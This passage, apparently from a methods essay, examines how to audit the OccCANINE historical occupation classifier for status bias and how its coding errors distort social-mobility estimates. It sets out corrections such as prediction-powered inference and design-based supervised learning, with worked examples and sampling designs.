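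The developers' smooth trend line was almost straight, so a broad curve is unlikely, but a small cluster of occupations with low recall could still go unnoticed. If 20 codes near the middle of the scale had recall 40 percentage points below the rest, average recall across the 1,055 codes would drop by less than 1 point and the slope would hardly change.

Recall counts every wrong code equally, whether it raises or lowers a person's recorded status. Suppose the classifier codes 5 per cent of servants as unspecified workers and 5 per cent of judges as farmers. Recall is 0.95 for both occupations, but the average recorded status of servants rises by 1.1 HISCAM points and that of judges falls by 2.4. At the ends of the scale, errors can move people in only one direction. Judges already have the maximum score of 99, so any error that changes their score must lower it. An auditor can measure the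 direction of errors by subtracting the HISCAM score of the reference code from that of the predicted code, then averaging the differences at each level of status.

**Errors in the reference labels.** Because OccCANINE's training and test records come from the same archives, their reference codes can contain the same mistakes. Suppose one archive's coders always coded carpenters described as "jobs with wood" as labourers. The classifier would learn to do the same, and the test would count those errors as correct.

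Faulty labels can also make a classifier look worse than it is. Dahl and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers coded British bankruptcy records and records from the Danish West Indies with text-matching rules, which sometimes missed unusual or compound job titles. Manual checks confirmed that some people with occupations had the code for "no occupation", so some of OccCANINE's apparent errors on those entries were correct.

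### Archives unlike the test set

Historians will often use OccCANINE on archives it was not trained on, where its agreement with existing codes was only 64 to 90 per cent. An appendix table in the latest version of the developers' paper gives much lower figures for five of the six archives tested, from 28 per cent for the British bankruptcies to 79 per cent for the Swedish strikes, without explaining the difference.

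Manual checks gave better results. Dahl and colleagues compared the program's codes with the official definitions for 367 Copenhagen burial records and for the occupations of 500 Norwegian students' fathers. They judged 89 per cent of the Copenhagen codes and 87 per cent of the Norwegian codes strictly correct, and about 95 per cent of each set correct or nearly so. However, a checker who sees the program's suggestion first may accept a plausible code that they would not have chosen when coding from scratch.

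The developers did not publish a status slope for any of these archives. Error rates can differ far more by status when 36 per cent of codes are wrong than when 4 per cent are. Suppose the error rate in the test data rises from 3 to 5 per cent over 50 HISCAM points, as the later slope with the training count implies. If errors were nine times as common at every level of status in a new archive, the rate would rise from 27 to 45 per cent, a gap of 18 points. Errors may not grow in proportion, though, and the gap could shrink or change direction.

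The pooled slope may also hide differences between languages in the test set, where accuracy ranges from 90 per cent for German to 99.8 per cent for Catalan. If high-status occupations came disproportionately from the harder languages, the slope would partly reflect language. Positive and negative slopes in different languages could also cancel out. Separate regressions for the largest sources would show whether either has happened.

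Dahl and colleagues advise users to check at least 100 random records from their own archive. A sample of 100 gives a reasonable estimate of overall accuracy but is a very weak test for status bias. If it contains 50 records from higher-status occupations and 50 from lower-status ones, and accuracy is around 90 per cent, the check has 80 per cent power only for differences of about 17 percentage points or more. Detecting a 5-point difference with the same power would take about 565 records from each group. In 2024 the developers estimated that checking 100 records takes about an hour, so the larger check would take about 11 hours.

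### Equal recall, equal precision and calibration

Researchers who study fairness use several definitions of equal performance:

- Equalised odds requires the same recall and the same false-positive rate in every group.
- Predictive parity requires the same precision in every group.
- Calibration within groups requires the classifier's probabilities to be equally reliable for everyone. When it gives codes a probability of 0.9, for example, 90 per cent of them should be correct in each group.

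A classifier can satisfy one fairness criterion and violate another. Take the code for merchants, and suppose that 20 per cent of men with high-status fathers are merchants but only 2 per cent of men with low-status fathers are. In both groups the classifier finds 90 per cent of the merchants and wrongly codes 1 per cent of the other men as merchants, so it satisfies equalised odds. But its precision is 96 per cent for the sons of high-status fathers and 65 per cent for the sons of low-status fathers.

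To reach 96 per cent precision for the second group with the same recall, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of about 0.08 per cent in that group, a twelfth of the rate in the first. That would achieve predictive parity but violate equalised odds. An imperfect classifier cannot satisfy both criteria when the category is more common in one group than in the other. An audit therefore needs to define "unbiased" before testing for it.

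The later OccCANINE audit seems to test only recall, so it cannot support a claim of equal precision. The developers also did not test calibration by status, which matters because they suggest that users accept codes above a chosen confidence level and review the rest by hand. Suppose the accepted codes are correct 96 per cent of the time for low-status occupations and 90 per cent for high-status ones. The accepted codes would then be wrong two and a half times as often for high-status occupations.

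Good calibration does not guarantee equal recall across groups. The best possible models that Pfohl and colleagues analyse are calibrated for each group, but their error rates usually differ when an outcome is more common in one group than in another.

### Equal performance and fair use

Whether a use is fair depends on what the errors do to people, and a classifier that performs equally well for two groups can still do almost all its harm to one. Suppose a government office uses a modern occupation coder to screen claims for a miners' lung disease, and the coder has a recall of 0.95 for both miners and clerks. Five in every hundred miners lose their compensation because of a wrong code. Clerks were not entitled to compensation, so a wrong code does them no harm unless they have to answer questions about a claim they never made.

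Unequal performance can also be harmless. If a historian uses OccCANINE only to count farmers, it hardly matters whether the program confuses judges with lawyers.

The gap between groups can also close because a classifier gets worse for all of them. If a developer changes a classifier so that recall falls from 0.97 for one group and 0.93 for another to 0.90 for both, the gap disappears but both groups receive more wrong codes. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* warns that an audit can record an improvement in fairness that came from making a model worse for everybody. Reporting each group's performance as well as the gap makes such a change visible.

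### Reporting a null result

A reader can judge a null result only if the audit includes enough information to show what the test could have found. A good report would contain:

- the slope and its confidence interval, converted into percentage points over a stated difference in status, next to the overall error rate;
- the equivalence margin, who chose it and when, and whether the result is below the margin, above it or inconclusive;
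- the smallest gap that the audit could detect with 80 per cent power;
- the number of categories in the regression and the number left out, with the reasons and the share of records in each group;
- the test count and recall of every category, so that readers can look for clusters of weak ones;
- precision as well as recall, and the average change in status that the errors cause;
- the origin of the reference labels and how often independent coders agree on them;
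- separate results for the main sources, and for at least one archive outside the training data.

Dahl and colleagues already provide several of these, including the slopes, their standard errors, the plots and the number of codes. They could calculate the rest from their existing predictions, except for the margin, which requires asking historians, and the agreement between coders, which requires at least two people to code the same records independently.

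## What the errors do to studies that use the labels

Historians often use occupation codes to measure social mobility, the extent to which people's status differs from their parents'. Even a classifier with the same error rate for every group can make a society look more mobile than it was, because wrong codes hide some of the resemblance between fathers and sons. Historians can correct for this with a sample of hand-checked records, but the 100 records that Dahl and colleagues recommend as a minimum are usually too few.

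### A gap of 50 points that shrinks to 39

Suppose 20 per cent of fathers have high status. Sixty per cent of their sons also have high status, compared with 10 per cent of other men's sons. The gap of 50 percentage points measures how strongly status passes from father to son.

Suppose a classifier puts 4 per cent of high-status people in the low-status group and 4 per cent of low-status people in the high-status group, and its errors for fathers and sons are independent. Errors in the sons' codes alone lower the recorded share with high status from 60 to 59.2 per cent for sons of high-status fathers and raise it from 10 to 13.2 per cent for sons of low-status fathers, which reduces the gap from 50 to 46 points.

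Errors in the fathers' codes do more damage. Among 1,000 fathers, the classifier correctly records 192 of the 200 high-status men, but it also records 32 of the 800 low-status men as high-status. One in seven of the fathers recorded as high-status therefore has low status. Their sons lower the average for that group, and the gap shrinks to 39 points.

The general formula is

measured gap = true gap × (recall − f) × (precision − m)

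Recall and precision here refer to the high-status group as a whole. The letter f is the share of low-status people whom the classifier records as high-status, and m is the share of people recorded as low-status who are really high-status. In the example, the calculation is 50 × 0.92 × 0.847 = 39. Recall reflects errors about sons and precision reflects errors about fathers, so a mobility researcher needs an audit that tests both.

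The next table changes the error rates but keeps the true gap at 50 points.

| High-status people misread | Low-status people misread | Overall error rate | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 4.0% | 39 points |
| 10% | 4% | 5.2% | 35 points |
| 10% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 38 points |
| 4% | 10% | 8.8% | 30 points |
| 10% | 10% | 10.0% | 27 points |

Raising the error rate for high-status people from 4 to 10 per cent lowers the measured gap from 39 to 35 points, mostly because the classifier then makes more errors overall. When the overall rate stays at 4 per cent, the same increase lowers the gap by only about one point. For this kind of study, the total number of errors matters more than how evenly they are spread across the two groups.

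Differences in error rates between archives can be more misleading. A historian who compared an archive with 4 per cent errors to one with 10 per cent would find gaps of 39 and 27 points, and might conclude that the second society was much more mobile, even though mobility was the same in both.

A wrong occupation code does not always put someone in the wrong status group, so a classifier that miscodes 4 per cent of records assigns fewer than 4 per cent of people to the wrong group.

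The errors for fathers and sons may also not be independent. OccCANINE gives identical descriptions identical codes, so if a clerk wrote "agent" for both father and son, the program could make the same mistake twice. In an extreme case where fathers and sons with the same true status always share their errors, the measured gap would be 58 points, and the society would look less mobile than it was.

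### How much errors have distorted real studies

Corrections for measurement error have greatly changed estimates of mobility in American history. Using linked census records from 1850 to 1940, Ward (2023) found in *Intergenerational Mobility in American History* that accounting for race and for errors in fathers' recorded status could double the estimated persistence of status between generations. *Spurious Mobility in Imperfectly Linked Historical Data* corrects for links that join a man to the wrong person's record. The corrected relationship between fathers' and sons' status ranks was 50 to 100 per cent stronger for white men born between 1832 and 1910. These errors weaken the measured relationship in the same way as errors from automatic coders.

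Coding errors also affect studies of people who change jobs, because a person whose code differs between two surveys seems to have changed occupation. If each code is 96 per cent accurate and errors are independent, about 8 per cent of people who stay in the same job will appear to have moved. *How bad is occupational coding error?* estimates that uncorrected errors inflate measured occupational mobility by about 90 per cent.

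*Confused about Careers?* (2025), a working paper from Denmark's central bank, reports that coders tend to confuse occupations that involve similar tasks. Comparing the tasks in two jobs instead of their codes might therefore reduce the error, but *How bad is occupational coding error?* found that this still overstated mobility by 75 per cent. Historians who replace HISCO codes with HISCAM scores may likewise be left with much of the distortion.

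Changes in coding quality can also create false trends. *The Rise in Occupational Coding Mismatches and Occupational Mobility, 1991–2020* (2025) examines why mismatches increased. Mismatches can arise when coders classify the same job differently or when respondents describe it inconsistently, so an increase could look like more frequent job changes. In *Reconciling Occupational Mobility in the Current Population Survey*, vom Lehn, Ellsworth and Kroff (2022) compared two measures of occupational mobility that gave different trends in a US labour survey. After estimating the error in each, they concluded that mobility had fallen, particularly since 2000.

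Manual coding has these problems too. In *Measuring and Detecting Errors in Occupational Coding*, Belloni, Brugiavini and colleagues used specialist software and an expert to recode 2,790 Dutch job descriptions from a survey of people aged 50 and over. The survey's original human coders had chosen a different first digit for 28 per cent of last jobs and 30 per cent of current jobs. OccCANINE disagreed with the existing first digit in 4 to 30 per cent of cases on the six archives outside its training data. The comparison is rough because the classifications and records differ, but it gives no reason to assume that human coders would do better.

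Survey researchers can prevent some errors by asking respondents for more detail during the survey. *SOCbot* (2026) builds a language model into the survey software for this purpose. Historians cannot question the people in their records, so they have to correct the results afterwards.

A larger archive doesn't remove the bias. With 100,000 father-son pairs, the 95% confidence interval in the first example would run from about 38 to 40 points, far from the true 50. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which labels were 90% accurate, but 95% confidence intervals from a regression contained the true value only 40% of the time.

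### Prediction-powered inference

Dahl and colleagues recommend two corrections for sensitive applications. Both combine automatic labels for the whole archive with hand-checked labels for a random sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate the average error in the sample and subtract it from the result for the archive. For a simple average, such as the share of people with high status, the estimate is

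corrected share = (1/N) Σ fᵢ − (1/n) Σ (fⱼ − yⱼ)

The first sum covers all N people in the archive, and the second covers the n people in the hand-checked sample. The automatic label f and the hand-assigned label y are 1 for high status and 0 for low status. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (f − y) / n + variance of f / N)

In the first example, the classifier labels 22.4 per cent of people as high-status, although the true share is 20 per cent. Suppose a historian checks 500 of 100,000 records and finds 16 people wrongly labelled high-status and four wrongly labelled low-status. The net overcount is 12 in 500, or 2.4 points, so the corrected share is 20 per cent, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. Without the classifier's labels, the 500 hand-checked records would give a margin of 3.5 points, and the historian would need to check about 2,000 to reduce it to 1.8.

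Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, list three assumptions:

- The checked records are a random sample of the archive, so their errors are typical of the rest.
- The classifier did not learn from the checked records. A historian who retrains OccCANINE on 500 records cannot use the same 500 to estimate its errors, because it will do unusually well on them and the confidence interval will be too narrow.
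- Every record contains the information that the classifier and the analysis need.

A historian with too few hand-coded records for separate training and checking can use cross-fitting. The historian divides the records into, say, five parts, trains the classifier on four, predicts the labels in the fifth, and repeats until every part has been predicted.

The correction does not require an accurate classifier, but poor labels can make the estimate noisier than one from the hand-checked sample alone. Song and colleagues show that automatic labels help only if their variance is less than twice their covariance with the true labels. For a rare category in a large archive, this means the classifier's precision must be above about one half. The code for judges in the earlier example had a precision of 0.47, so basic prediction-powered inference would give a slightly noisier estimate of the number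 of judges than the checked sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the automatic labels less weight when they are less informative.

### When fathers and sons both have automatic codes

In a mobility study, the outcome (the son's status) and the explanatory variable (the father's status) both contain errors. Correcting only the sons' codes in the first example would raise the measured gap from 39 to 42 points.

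Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, describe a method that can correct both. In its basic form, it is

corrected gap = A + (H − C)

A is the gap calculated from automatic codes for the unchecked pairs. For the checked pairs, H is the gap calculated from hand-assigned codes, and C is the gap calculated from automatic codes. If A is 39 points, H is 47 and C is 37, the corrected gap is 49 points.

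With 1,000 randomly chosen pairs from an archive of 100,000, the corrected estimate in the example would have a margin of error of about 4.6 points, compared with 7.1 points for the hand-assigned codes alone. Both ranges include the true gap, while the uncorrected estimate is wrong despite its very small margin. Kluger and colleagues calculate the margin in a real study with the bootstrap, the resampling method described earlier. The procedure also works if the historian checked some kinds of records more often than others, provided the calculation accounts for this.

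Kluger and colleagues tested the method on a regression of house prices on income, road density and the brightness of lights at night. They used actual measurements of road density and brightness for 1,500 of the 40,000 locations and satellite predictions for the rest. Over 10,000 simulations, treating the predictions as correct consistently overstated the effect of brightness. The corrected estimate was approximately unbiased and varied less than one based only on the 1,500 locations.

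### Design-based supervised learning

Egami and colleagues developed the other correction for outcomes that come from automatic labels, such as the son's status in a study where the father's status is already known. The historian trains a second model, g, to predict the hand-assigned label from the automatic label and other information in the record. The method then replaces each person's label with

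ỹ = g + (R / π) × (y − g)

R is 1 if the historian checked the record and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the record is chosen for checking. For an unchecked record, ỹ is the prediction. For a checked record, the formula adds the prediction's error, multiplied by the number of records that the checked one represents.

Suppose the historian checks 1 per cent of records, so π is 0.01, and the model gives someone a 0.9 probability of high status. If the hand check confirms high status, ỹ is 0.9 + 100 × 0.1 = 10.9. If it shows low status, ỹ is 0.9 − 100 × 0.9 = −89.1. A single value is not a meaningful measure of one person's status, but the values average to the right answer over many people. The historian can use them in an ordinary regression.

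The correction is valid even when the second model is poor, as long as the historian knows π and π is above zero for every record. Egami and colleagues also use cross-fitting, so they never train the model on the records whose errors it helps to estimate.

### Tests of the two corrections

Egami and colleagues estimated how common each category was in a range of text collections, using only 100 hand-assigned labels per task. In one test, a language model identified misinformation with 77.6 per cent accuracy. The share of misinformation estimated from its raw labels was off by 9 percentage points, and the 95 per cent intervals contained the true share in only 0.6 per cent of simulations. Design-based supervised learning removed the bias, and its intervals contained the true share in 96.2 per cent of simulations. But its typical error was 4.3 points, only slightly better than the 5.0 points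 from the 100 hand-assigned labels alone.

Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared the two corrections on regressions in four text collections, using labels from four language models. On average, both corrections gave estimates closer to those from the full set of expert labels than a small expert sample did. Design-based supervised learning usually did best, but on one collection it did worse than both prediction-powered inference and the expert sample, and the researchers could not identify why. They used at least 200 expert labels because the corrections became unstable below that number.

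In simulations in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), a good prediction model, used with 200 hand-assigned labels and cross-fitting, produced intervals that contained the true value 94 per cent of the time and were, on average, slightly narrower than those from 800 hand-assigned labels alone.

All these tests treat the hand-assigned labels as correct, but two historians might choose different codes for a bare "constable". Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, add a second stage of checking. In their main example, two people label each record in the sample, and an expert decides the correct label for a random subset. The expert can review a larger share of the records where the two disagree, but must also review some where they agree, because both may have made the same mistake. The method uses the expert's decisions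 to correct the human labels, then uses the corrected human labels to correct the automatic ones. In experiments with simulated data and Wikipedia comments, its typical error was 10 to 17 per cent lower than with the expert's labels alone, provided the other human labels were informative.

### What 100 records can show

Checking 100 random records can quickly show that a tool works badly on a particular archive, and Dahl and colleagues ask users to publish the accuracy they find. If 96 of the 100 codes are correct, the Wilson interval for the tool's accuracy runs from 90 to 98 per cent. If every wrong code moved someone into the wrong status group, error rates of 2 to 10 per cent could reduce a true mobility gap of 50 points to anything between 27 and 45, so the check can't show whether the distortion is modest or severe.

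The sample is also too small to compare groups. Even at 96 per cent accuracy, comparing 50 records from each half of the status scale would reliably detect only differences of about 11 percentage points or more. In an archive where 20 per cent of people have high status, a random sample of 100 would contain about 20 of them, and the smallest detectable difference would rise to about 14 points. A rare occupation would probably not appear at all. If judges make up 0.1 per cent of the records, the sample has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none.

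A hundred labels may be enough to correct a simple share, as in the tests by Egami and colleagues, but not a mobility estimate. With 100 father-son pairs, the margin around the corrected gap in the example would be about 14 points, larger than the 11-point distortion the historian wants to remove. With 1,000 pairs, it would be 4.6 points. At ten seconds a description, the speed Dahl and colleagues assume for a highly experienced researcher, coding the 2,000 occupations in those pairs by hand would take about 5.6 hours. Even if careful checking took several times as long, the time would be reasonable for a study whose main result depends on these codes.

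### Sampling by status and rarity

A historian can learn more from the same amount of work by checking some kinds of records more often than others. True status is unknown before the check, but the historian can group records by the HISCAM score and training count of the code the classifier assigned. The next table uses invented figures for an archive of 100,000 people and 1,000 checks.

| Assigned code | Records | Error rate | Checks, random sample | Checks, equal groups | People each check represents, equal groups |
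|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High status, common | 15,000 | 4% | 150 | 250 | 60 |
| High status, rare | 5,000 | 14% | 50 | 250 | 20 |
| Low status, common | 77,000 | 3% | 770 | 250 | 308 |
| Low status, rare | 3,000 | 12% | 30 | 250 | 12 |

Equal groups reduce the margin of error for rare high-status codes from about 10 points to 4, but raise it for overall accuracy from 1.2 to 1.7 points. The historian also has to weight each check by the number of people it represents. Without weights, the equal groups would give an overall accuracy of about 92 per cent instead of the true 96.

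These groups measure precision directly, because they are defined by the assigned codes. Recall is harder to estimate, because a judge miscoded as a farm worker falls in the largest group, the common low-status codes. Each check in that group represents 308 people, so finding one or two such judges could change the estimate a great deal. A historian who needs recall should therefore keep a larger share of the checks in that group.

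A historian studying mobility should sample father-son pairs and check both codes. In the first example, choosing half of the 1,000 pairs from those whose father is recorded as high-status would reduce the margin around the corrected gap from 4.6 to 3.9 points. A simple random sample would need about 1,400 pairs to reach the same margin.

Dahl and colleagues also suggest reviewing only the low-confidence records. This improves those codes but cannot support either correction by itself, because the accepted codes have no chance of being checked and the historian learns nothing about their errors. The solution is to review every low-confidence record, which gives those records a π of 1, and to check a random sample of the accepted ones, selected with a known, lower probability.
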